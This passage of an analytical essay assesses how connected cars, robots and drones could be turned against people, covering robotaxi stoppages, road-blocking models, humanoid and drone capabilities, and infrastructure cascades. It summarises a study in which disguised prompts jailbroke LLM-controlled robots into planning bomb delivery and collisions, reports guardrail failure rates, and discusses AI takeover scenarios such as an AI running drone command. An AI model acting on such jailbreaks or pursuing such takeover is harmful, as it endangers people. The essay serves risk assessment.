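A signature proves where an update came from, but not that it is safe. The maker will sign a bug it has not noticed, and an intruder who alters the code before signing also gets a valid signature. The second check is to release the update to a small group of cars first, as CrowdStrike promised to do with its own updates after a faulty one. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears in 1% of cars on the first day. Among 100 cars, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Among 1,000 cars, it is over 99.9%. A staged release is a strong defence against ordinary faults if somebody is watching and can halt it, but a weak one against an attacker who writes the update to behave normally until a chosen date.

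Two UN regulations now cover vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. UN Regulation 155 requires a maker to show that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and to monitor attacks. UN Regulation 156 requires a maker to protect updates against tampering, record which vehicles have which software, and ensure that a failed update leaves the car safe. In the European Union, the rules have applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. They did not require makers to rebuild the millions of cars already on the road. The United States does not use this approval system, and its general guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

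Neither check helps if the maker is the attacker, or if its government orders it to attack. In 2025, Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested a Chinese-made electric bus and found that the maker could remotely access the battery and power controls to install updates. In theory, the maker could stop the bus or make it unusable, but it could not drive it remotely. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department barred certain Chinese and Russian software from connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. There is no public evidence that a maker has used an update for such an attack, and a company that did would lose its foreign customers.

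### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

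That precaution had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo (2026) told Californian regulators in a filing that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it in most places the next day.

According to the filing, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops, an average of about two per car, that lasted two minutes or longer and in which, by the regulators' definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Some were due to ordinary congestion. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car in the rest, fewer than 64 stops. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a similar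 number, 63 reported cases of cars stopped in junctions, but the two counts may not cover the same cars, because Waymo's includes vehicles parked out of the way.

At the City Hall hearing, Waymo disclosed that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its whole fleet. The cars had no common mechanical fault, but they all depended on these people. When the number of helpers is fixed, the queue for help can grow very suddenly. If each check took a minute, for example, 70 people could answer 4,200 requests an hour. At 4,000 requests an hour, few cars would wait long. At 5,000, the queue would grow by 800 an hour, and a car that joined it after the first hour would wait more than 11 minutes.

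Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also says the blackout knocked out mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Both explanations could be true, since a poor connection would make each request take longer.

The experts also disagree about the remedy. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote assistance and require a backup for it, according to Cyprus Mail. Riggs has the better answer to this failure, because a car that can handle a dark junction alone doesn't need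 to queue for remote assistance. Cummings's backup would still matter when a car meets something it can't interpret.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that a district has lost power. It sent the change to the whole fleet as an update, through the kind of channel an attacker would most want to control.

The next mass stoppage came on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio stranded dozens of Waymo cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed, and that one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. Nobody reported an injury. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher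 robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Wuhan stoppage began at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of busy roads, including an expressway. A traffic police officer quoted by GDN Online said at least 100 cars were affected. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so about a tenth of the local fleet failed.

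Police reported no injuries. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic. One told reporters that his calls through the car's emergency button kept dropping and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site iFeng.

The police blamed a "system failure". The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had published a more detailed cause nearly four months later. A commentary on iFeng (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that losing contact with Baidu's cloud servers triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. That would explain why so many stopped at once, but no official source has confirmed it. It also wouldn't explain why the connection failed or why most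 of the fleet kept going.

If the commentary is right, Wuhan was a purer common-mode failure than San Francisco, because it came from a server that all the cars relied on, with no blackout or difficult junction involved.

China's regulators reacted more strongly than California's. They stopped issuing new licences for driverless taxis in April and reviewed the whole industry until late June. Baidu's service returned to Wuhan at about the start of August, but only in three districts. The commentary also describes a draft national standard, finished in June, that requires a car to use its own systems to handle a weak connection or a failure of remote assistance.

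San Diego's public transport agency opposed Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars might block its buses and trams. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejected the objection as outside the scope of its review because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe on the road. The commission had asked Waymo to explain its procedures for major disruptions, and it approved the expansion in August, six weeks after the trouble in the Presidio.

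### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless car that can't continue is supposed to reach the least risky state it can. On a quiet street that usually means stopping, because a stationary car can't hit anybody. Designers therefore make stopping the default, which is the main reason the two fleets blocked traffic instead of crashing into it.

A car that stops on a fast road may be hit from behind. A driver at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 70 metres to stop. A driver who first notices a stationary taxi from closer than that, at night or around a bend, will hit it or swerve. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the backs of stalled taxis. Nobody was hurt, which may have been partly luck.

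Stopped cars can also harm people elsewhere by delaying emergency crews. At 5:46 pm on the night of the San Francisco blackout, Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that he sent five such messages in three hours. Waymo told the regulators that it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved. It also said the event raised no safety issue that the regulators' proceeding needed to address, which is hard to accept after a car blocked a fire engine.

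An earthquake or wildfire would make the same failure much worse, because it could cut power and mobile service across a whole region just as people tried to leave and emergency crews tried to get in. According to Cyprus Mail, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters after the blackout that regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

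Pulling over can be more dangerous than stopping immediately. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from General Motors' Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. The safe response depends on what the car can detect around it, so no single rule built into the fleet in advance can cover every case. California suspended Cruise's permits after the crash, and General Motors later closed the taxi business.

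### How many stopped cars would block a city

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated what would happen if an attacker disabled many connected cars at once. They used percolation, a concept from physics that describes how scattered obstacles suddenly join into a barrier. One stopped car on a three-lane road slows traffic, but three side by side block the road.

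In the model, two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because a third car cannot squeeze between them. On a road of length L, the probability that a randomly placed pair stands that close together is

q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

where s is 14 metres. For a road with k lanes and n stopped cars in each lane, the probability that some group of cars blocks every lane is

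P = 1 − (1 − q^(k−1))^(n^k)

On one kilometre of a two-lane road, q, the chance that a given pair of stopped cars in different lanes blocks the road, is about 2.8%. Six stopped cars in each lane make 36 possible pairs, so the probability that the road is blocked is 1 − 0.972^36, or about 64%. On a three-lane road, the same density gives only about 15%, because three cars have to line up. With 13 stopped cars in each of the three lanes, the probability rises to 82%. The number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of cars, so a small increase in the density of stopped cars can take a road from probably open to probably blocked.

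Vivek and colleagues checked the formula against simulated drivers and the recorded positions of real vehicles on American roads, and it fitted both closely. They then applied it to every street in Manhattan, closing each one at random with the probability the formula gave for its length and number of lanes.

| Disabled cars per kilometre of each lane | Effect on Manhattan in the model |
|---|---|
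| About 5 | Disruptive traffic jams begin |
| Up to about 10 | Small areas are cut off, but nearly every hospital and fire station can still be reached |
| About 13 | The street network splits into separate pieces of similar size |
| About 20 | Almost all roads are blocked |
| About 30 or more | Only junctions with a hospital or fire station still have access to one |

The critical figure of 13 is about 10% of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or about 30% of the cars there in medium traffic. With fewer than about 2,500 disabled cars, the network kept more than 95% of its links, but in one run 2,500 cars closed over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

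Driverless taxis are far too few to reach the critical density. At the start of 2026, Waymo's entire American fleet was just over 2,500 cars, spread over five metropolitan areas, and made up fewer than one in 100,000 vehicles in the country. In the model, Manhattan would have stayed connected even if all of them had been there and stopped. If Manhattan has roughly 2,400 kilometres of traffic lanes, splitting it at 13 cars per kilometre would take about 31,000 cars, more than 12 times Waymo's fleet. The fleet is growing, but it would have to grow many times over and concentrate in one place.

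Conventional connected cars are a more serious candidate. The four largest makers each account for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimated that disabling all of one maker's cars at rush hour would split Manhattan's road network with a probability above 40%, and that disabling two makers' cars would raise the probability above 95%. Most cars weren't connected when they wrote, though. A later paper, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), put the connected share of American vehicles at 20%. At that rate, an attacker who controlled one maker's connected cars might have reached only about 2% of the traffic. Nearly all new cars are connected, so this protection weakens as they replace older ones.

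The estimate also assumes that an attacker can stop moving cars all at once, which the website flaws of 2024 did not allow. In the model, cars stop dead in their lanes, but a driver whose engine cuts out can usually still steer and roll to the kerb. Drivers can also push a light car aside or drive onto the pavement to get past. The thresholds are therefore probably too low for human-driven cars.

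For driverless taxis, the thresholds may be too high. Waymo's cars jammed parts of San Francisco at a tiny fraction of the critical density. If the blackout area had about 1,000 kilometres of lanes, there was less than one Waymo per kilometre. The model places stopped cars at random and ignores junctions, assuming that very few would block one. But the dark traffic lights made cars stop at junctions, where one vehicle can obstruct two streets. Vivek and colleagues also point out that ordinary congestion can build up behind a few stopped cars well below the threshold. Stopped cars can therefore badly disrupt a city's traffic without percolation, which is needed only to make most of the city impassable.

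Their proposed defence is to divide the cars among separate communication networks. With 20 networks of equal size, an intruder who took over one would have less than a 10% chance of splitting the city. A taxi operator could similarly divide its fleet into groups with separate servers and update schedules. The groups would still share any bugs in their common software, so this helps more against a break-in or server failure than against a bad update.

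### From stopping to crashing

A fault has already stopped many self-driving cars at once. An attacker who got into an operator's servers could plausibly do the same on purpose, perhaps just by cutting the connection. The attacker would not have to understand the driving software, because many of the cars stop when something goes wrong.

Making cars crash is harder than stopping them because most faults in a well-designed car lead to a stop. An attacker would need software that keeps the car moving and drives it badly. If the car has a driver, the software would also have to overcome that person's braking. A driverless taxi has nobody to brake, though it may have a second system that watches for collisions and brakes independently. A malicious update could defeat that system too if it accepts software from the same source as the main one. The Jeep hack shows that some cars could be made to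 crash. A large coordinated crash is still an extrapolation, and its plausibility depends mainly on how well makers guard their signing keys and how they build the last few layers of control before the brakes.

The faulty overnight update that Thomas imagines has a partial precedent. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, endangering children. The cars shared the same fault, but it did not cause mass crashes, since they encountered school buses one at a time over several months. No child was hurt.

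A shared bug causes many crashes at once only if many cars meet its trigger at the same time. A common trigger would probably show up in testing or among the first cars to get the update. A rare trigger can stay hidden, but the accidents it causes are usually spread out over time. The exception is a rare event that affects cars everywhere at the same time, such as a large blackout or an unusual date in the cars' clocks. The San Francisco blackout was one such event, and the cars there responded by waiting.

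Cars could not kill a large part of the population. If the world had 20,000 driverless taxis, nearly six times as many as Waymo's fleet and Baidu's Wuhan fleet combined, and each killed five people before it was wrecked, 100,000 people would die. That would be a terrible catastrophe, but about as many people die on the world's roads in an ordinary month.

Connected cars give a larger bound. The United States has about 290 million vehicles. Suppose an attacker controls every car from a manufacturer that made a tenth of them, and a tenth of those cars, or 2.9 million, are on the road at the time. American police record about 150 crashes for every death, so if all 2.9 million cars crashed and the crashes were as deadly as usual, about 19,000 people would die. If the crashes were 10 times as deadly, about 190,000 people would die. That is nearly five years of American road deaths in one day,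 but less than 0.1% of the population. Even one death for each of those 2.9 million cars would be less than 1% of the population.

To kill many more people, the attacker would have to control cars from several makers at once, including older cars with no connection, and make parked cars drive off with nobody inside. Each car would also have to keep killing people after its first collision, but a wrecked car usually cannot drive, and people would leave the roads within minutes. These figures leave out deaths caused by blocked ambulances and fire engines, which would occur even if every car only stopped.

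## Robots and drones: what they could do to people

People can escape a hostile car by going indoors. A robot uprising would require machines that can follow people inside, and very few robots can. Most of the millions of robots in use in 2026 weld car bodies, carry shelves or vacuum floors, and there are only tens of thousands of humanoids. Armed drones are the exception, because armies buy them by the million and already use them to kill.

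### Counting the robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, publishes the most widely used robot counts. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Most industrial robots are arms that weld, paint or move parts. Factories bolt them to the floor, usually behind a fence or a sensor that stops the arm when somebody comes close.

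An industrial robot arm can easily kill a person within its reach. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne counted 41 deaths in 26 years, most of them involving stationary robots. A hijacked stationary arm might strike a technician inside the fence, but it could not follow anyone else.

Mobile robots mostly carry things. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The true totals are higher, because the figures cover only a sample of 238 suppliers. Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed a million robots in its warehouses. Many are low platforms that need a smooth floor and move shelves around areas closed to people. Pavement delivery robots travel at about walking pace and have no arms. IFR also counts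 almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mainly for household chores. These are sometimes exposed to attack through their makers' servers, but they are small and weak.

Counts of humanoid robots vary by source. IFR includes only full-size models, over 140 cm tall, for commercial and professional use. Fortune (2026) reports a higher figure from the research firm Omdia. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives another count, and Counterpoint Research (2026) updates it for the first half of 2026. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports the highest count for that half-year, from the head of a Chinese industry body. That count is about twice the Smart Analytics Global figure in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), though China's share is about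 97% in both.

| Who counted | Period | Humanoids shipped, sold or installed |
|---|---|---|
| IFR, full-size only | 2025 | About 7,000 |
| Omdia | 2025 | More than 13,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | 2025 | 16,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | About 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | More than 22,000 |
| Chinese industry body | First half of 2026 | More than 40,000 |

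Makers shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

Few of these robots do heavy work. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% and logistics at 5% of the total in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global classed over 70% of shipments as industrial and commercial, but that category could include robots that greet customers in shops. The largest concentrations may be in places full of visitors. The Chinese maker Agibot expected to have about 1,000 robots at Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year.

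### What a humanoid can do

The G1, the best-selling humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, is about 1.3 metres tall. Unitree says its battery lasts about two hours, and that it can move at up to two metres a second and lift two or three kilograms with one arm. An adult could outrun it, and a closed door might well stop it. Bigger robots are more capable. Boston Dynamics says the version of Atlas it unveiled in January 2026 weighs 90 kg, can lift 50 kg and has a battery that lasts about four hours. Robots built specifically for running are much faster than the G1 on a prepared course.

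Atlas can change its own battery, and so can the Walker S2 from the Chinese company UBTech. People therefore could not count on such a robot running down after a few hours. But it would still need charged batteries, a working swapping station and electricity for charging, and its owner could remove these or switch them off.

A humanoid robot can hurt someone without being strong or skilful, because it can fall on them. The energy released is roughly the robot's weight multiplied by the height of its centre of mass. A 40 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres releases about 275 joules, and a 90 kg robot with its centre of mass at one metre releases about 880 joules. Cutting a humanoid's power can therefore be dangerous if someone is standing next to it, because it may collapse. Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, advised people in a 2025 essay to stay at least three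 metres from full-size walking robots.

Reliability limits humanoids more than strength does. IFR wrote in September 2026 that most humanoid applications were still specialised and often required a remote human operator. In December, IT之家 quoted a Counterpoint analyst who said factory and warehouse deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage. He expected clearer growth in these deployments in the first half of 2027.

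Makers' videos are a poor guide to what robots can do, because a maker can film 20 attempts and publish one. Independent tests are rarer, and some of the best known are over a year old. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried the home robot NEO for The Wall Street Journal in October 2025, a remote operator controlled it in every task she saw. The robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. In that year's BEHAVIOR challenge, a Stanford-led contest with 50 simulated household tasks, the winning software scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Robots have probably improved since, but loading a dishwasher is easier than chasing someone who is running away, shutting doors and throwing furniture.

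Because the robots depend on remote operators, an attacker would also need one person for each robot. An AI that could do the operators' job would remove that need, but it would first have to solve the control problem that robot makers are still working on.

### How many robot-hours an attacker would have

The time for which hijacked humanoids could act each day is

H = N × a × 24 × b / (b + c)

where N is the number of robots, a is the share in working order and within the attacker's reach, b is the battery life in hours and c is the charging time in hours.

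Based on Counterpoint's figures, there would probably be about 70,000 robots at the end of 2026: 16,000 from 2025, 38,000 from the first nine months of 2026, and perhaps another 16,000 from the last three. If we generously assume that an attacker controls half of them, and that each runs for two hours and then charges for two, they could operate for 420,000 robot-hours a day. If owners cut off the chargers, those 35,000 robots would have one charge each, or 70,000 robot-hours in total.

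The world's 8.2 billion people are awake for about 130 billion hours a day, roughly 300,000 times the humanoid fleet's total hours. If the Chinese industry body's higher count is right, the fleet is twice as large and the ratio is about 150,000 to one. Spread evenly across the world's population, 70,000 humanoids would come to about nine in a city of a million people. They could injure or kill people at gathering places such as a theme park or a trade fair before staff or police stopped them, but they could not overrun a city.

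### Robots that strangers could control

Security researchers have repeatedly taken complete control of Unitree's robots. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two of its robot dog models and two of its humanoid models. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that a worm could have used the flaw to spread between robots within Bluetooth range without human help. The attack the researchers published only restarted a robot.

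The researchers had contacted Unitree about the flaws in May, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the researchers disclosed the flaws publicly, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had meanwhile begun testing one of the affected models.

Bluetooth's short range limits such a worm. It might infect every vulnerable robot in a warehouse, but somebody would have to transport an infected robot for it to spread from a laboratory in Shanghai to one in Munich. A flaw in the maker's servers can be exploited from any distance. Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a German hacker conference in December 2025, that a server flaw let them take over any Unitree G1 connected to the internet.

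*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found new flaws that let a compromised Unitree G1 attack others nearby, though he tested this on only two robots in one room. Unitree fixed the flaws on its servers within about two months and paid him $5,000, a much better response than in 2025. The flaws inside the robot are harder to fix. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection in the robot, which weighs about 40 kg and could then seriously injure a child.

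Other manufacturers' robots may be safer than Unitree's. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of research on four-legged robots, describes stark differences between manufacturers and serious flaws across Unitree's fleet. But researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they are cheap and easy to buy, so other manufacturers' flaws may have received less attention. Unitree accounted for 26% of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, so an attacker with complete control of its robots would leave about three quarters of new humanoids unaffected.

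Some robots also take instructions through a language model, which turns a spoken or written request into a series of movements. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tried to get three such systems to carry out harmful tasks: a wheeled robot, a Unitree robot dog that was already on sale, and a language model for self-driving cars. All three refused direct requests. When the researchers disguised the requests, their success rate was often 100%, in tasks that included delivering a bomb, spying on people and running into them. They informed the makers before publishing.

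In these tests, the models' refusals were a weak safeguard, but the added danger was modest. The driving model only produced plans in response to short video clips, so no car moved. The robot dog took spoken requests, and someone close enough to talk to it could usually do as much harm with its remote control. Such an attack is more serious if it gives the attacker more than the robot's normal functions. Qu and colleagues did this in 2025 by taking full control of a robot's computer through its AI assistant.

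Researchers have since built guardrails, separate programs that check a robot's plans or movements. The tests in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) included the harder case of attackers who could see how the guardrail worked. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared several guardrails against five kinds of attack. Attackers still achieved a harmful result in 36% of cases with the weakest guardrail and in 5.75% with the best, RoboSafe. RoboSafe probably did better because it checks each movement just before the robot makes it, so it can block a dangerous action even when the request looked harmless.

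A failure rate of 5.75% is too high if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 12 times would succeed at least once about half the time. The tests also took place in a simulator, which gave RoboSafe the exact position of everything, whereas a real robot has to recognise a person from its camera images. An intruder with the kind of control Laflamme obtained could also delete any guardrail running on the robot's main computer. A separate circuit that limits the force of the motors, or an emergency stop button wired directly to them, would still work.

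### Armed drones

An attack drone has no safety system designed to keep it from killing people. Only its fuse, the link to its operator and the operator's decision can prevent it from doing so. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. United Nations monitors counted 577 civilians killed and 3,288 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine that year.

Navigation is the most automated part of a drone attack. Long-range drones such as the Iranian-designed Shahed fly to coordinates that a crew enters before launch. A pilot usually steers a small drone by video until software takes over for the last few hundred metres. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS writes that this software can raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The main reason is that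 the drone can finish its attack after jamming cuts off the pilot.

People still make most decisions about targets. Software can mark vehicles or soldiers in a drone's video, and the pilot picks one. Some older weapons find and attack particular kinds of target on their own. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for enemy radars and dives at them. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that drones used in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone that way.

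A person normally authorises a drone's strike, and the drone then detonates on impact. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukraine was using small groups of drones that coordinated the timing of their own strikes after a human had approved the attack. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not prohibit weapons that select their own targets. It is a fairly small technical step from a drone that follows a chosen target to one that selects its own. Selecting the right target in a street full of civilians is much harder, but an attacker who wanted to kill indiscriminately would not need a drone that could do so.

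Autonomy matters for mass killing because it removes the need for pilots. Flying 100,000 drones in one day would take over 6,000 pilots if each worked an eight-hour shift and completed a flight every half hour. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film by campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, shows swarms of tiny drones that find their victims by face recognition. The film's argument is partly right, because software can replace many pilots at little extra cost. But people would still have to make the drones, charge them, fit them with explosives and bring them within range.

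The cheapest attack drones have a short range. A typical small one flies 10 to 20 kilometres, on a battery that lasts perhaps half an hour. A Shahed can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, but it is larger and more expensive, and it is better suited to hitting buildings than people who are moving about. Both kinds destroy themselves when they attack, so a drone army has to be resupplied each time, unlike the robot armies in fiction that advance across a continent.

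Suppose an attacker captured all 4.5 million drones that Ukraine planned to buy in one year, and one in ten killed one person. The death toll would be 450,000, which is more than the estimates for a mass car attack but less than 0.01% of humanity. Armies use drones up quickly, so they hold far fewer than a year's supply at any moment, and most of those are stored in boxes without explosives.

Taking control of such a stock of drones is also much harder than hacking consumer robots. Unitree's G1s are nearly identical and depend on one company's servers. Ukraine's drones come from hundreds of makers, use different radios and software, and in many cases never connect to the internet. Crews arm them just before launch. Russian forces already try to jam or capture them every day, so weaknesses that might go unnoticed for years in an office product are found quickly. American forces in Iraq found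 in 2009 that insurgents had been watching unencrypted video from American drones, but the insurgents could not steer them.

Armies could weaken this protection themselves. If a country put most of its drones under one command system so that a few officers could direct thousands, an intruder or a bad update could affect all of them. An AI that already ran the system would not have to break in. The most plausible way for an AI to carry out a large drone attack therefore starts with a military giving it control to make decisions faster than the enemy. Human crews would still have to arm and launch the drones, unless the military had automated those jobs as well.

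### Could machines do without people?

Robots in 2026 cannot maintain the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on, but some forecasters expect that to change. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI wipes out humanity only after robots can run the economy without people.

Besides running assembly lines, such an economy would have to mine and refine metals, generate electricity, make chemicals and machine tools, transport everything, and repair its own robots. It could be smaller than today's economy because it would have no people to feed or house. Roughly 20 million people work in electricity supply worldwide, and data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At that ratio, supplying the data centres alone would take about 300,000 workers, more than four times the number of humanoid robots in existence. This estimate is crude, because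 a small grid needs more workers per unit of electricity than a large one, and robots could work longer hours than people.

Whether a robot population can maintain itself depends on how much work it takes to replace a robot. Let L be the robot-years of work needed to build one, including the mining, energy and parts behind it. Let T be a robot's working life in years, and s the share of all robot work that goes into making new robots. A fleet of N robots builds sN/L robots a year and loses N/T to wear. It can sustain itself only if

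s × T ≥ L

As a hypothetical example, if robots last five years and spend half their time building new ones, each new robot must take no more than 2.5 robot-years of work to keep the fleet from shrinking. If it takes only half a robot-year, the fleet grows by 80% a year. So once robots could do all the work, their numbers might rise very quickly.

It would be hard for robots to do all the work needed to keep themselves running. A fleet that could make 99% of its parts would still shrink once the supply of the last 1% ran out, and some of those parts are very hard to make. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers. Chip factories already move silicon wafers around automatically, but they rely on engineers to install and repair the equipment. An AI could stockpile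 chips and spare parts, which would give its robots some years to master the remaining jobs. It might not need to make today's best chips if older kinds could keep it running.

Forecasters disagree by decades about when this might be possible. In *AI 2027*, AI systems far more capable than people design new robots, and their owners convert car factories to build them. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that converting a tenth of American car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month, and in their scenario production is heading for a million a month by mid-2028. A million a month is nearly 190 times the rate of humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026, though the scenario's figure also includes other kinds of robot. If humanoid shipments tripled every year, slightly slower than they grew in 2026, they would reach a million a month in mid-2031. Market forecasts are lower still. IDC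 expects about 510,000 humanoids in the whole of 2030, and Omdia expects annual shipments to pass one million in the early 2030s.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations adopt and adapt to new technology slowly. Brooks predicted in January 2026 that robot hands in practical use would remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. He thinks human dexterity depends heavily on touch, which robots trained on video do not learn.

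The two sides disagree mainly about whether very capable AI could remove these obstacles. Sales forecasts and Brooks's prediction are based on engineers and companies continuing to work at roughly their present pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that millions of AI researchers will do years of engineering in months. Even then, builders would have to pour concrete, install machines and correct mistakes that appear only in production. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and, even with the government's full wartime support, did not reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. Given production at the end of 2026, a million robots a month by mid-2028 looks very unlikely. A robot economy in the 2030s or 2040s is more plausible, because both AI and robot shipments have been growing quickly.

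Governments could see such an economy coming, because nobody can hide mines, power stations and thousands of robot factories. But they might not stop it, because companies would be building the robots openly for profit, and each government would worry about falling behind the others.

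## Hitting many systems at once

When a power grid or a phone network fails, help usually comes from places that still work. Doomsday scenarios need many systems to fail together because that removes this help too. Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 shows how much it matters. According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association that then coordinated much of Europe's grid, operators reconnected the first line from abroad 18 minutes after the collapse. Nearly all of northern Italy, which borders countries that still had electricity, had power before 8 am. In Sicily, several attempts to restart the grid on its own failed, so the island had to wait until 4:38 pm for a supply from the mainland and did not fully recover until 9:40 pm. If Italy's neighbours had also lost power, the whole country would have had to restart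 without outside power, as operators tried to do in Sicily.

A failure can become that wide if it spreads from one kind of infrastructure to another, or if something hits many separate systems at once.

### How infrastructures depend on one another

Almost everything needs electricity, and the electricity supply depends on other systems. Phone masts, water pumps, filling stations and card terminals stop without mains or backup power. Power stations need fuel and often cooling water, and grid operators need communications to monitor and control distant substations. Card terminals also need a data connection, and a lorry driver who can't pay for fuel can't deliver diesel to a hospital's generator.

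These links can form loops. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, utilities cut power to districts to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of the cuts shut down equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which reduced the electricity supply further.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 showed how a power failure can spread to phone networks. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, traced the effect using signal readings from Portuguese phones. Before the blackout, fewer than 0.1% of users had no service. The share passed 10% within two hours and peaked that evening at more than a third, as batteries and generators ran down. Demand also rose because people whose home internet had failed switched to their phones. *Human Initiated Cascading Failures in Societal Infrastructures* treats such changes in behaviour as another way for failures to spread, besides physical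 links.

Backup power made a very large difference. More than 90% of customers of DIGI, a new operator with little backup power, lost service within four hours. At MEO, which had many more batteries, the share without service never rose much above 16%. According to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, batteries at Portuguese phone masts last two to eight hours, and operators support the most critical masts with generators.

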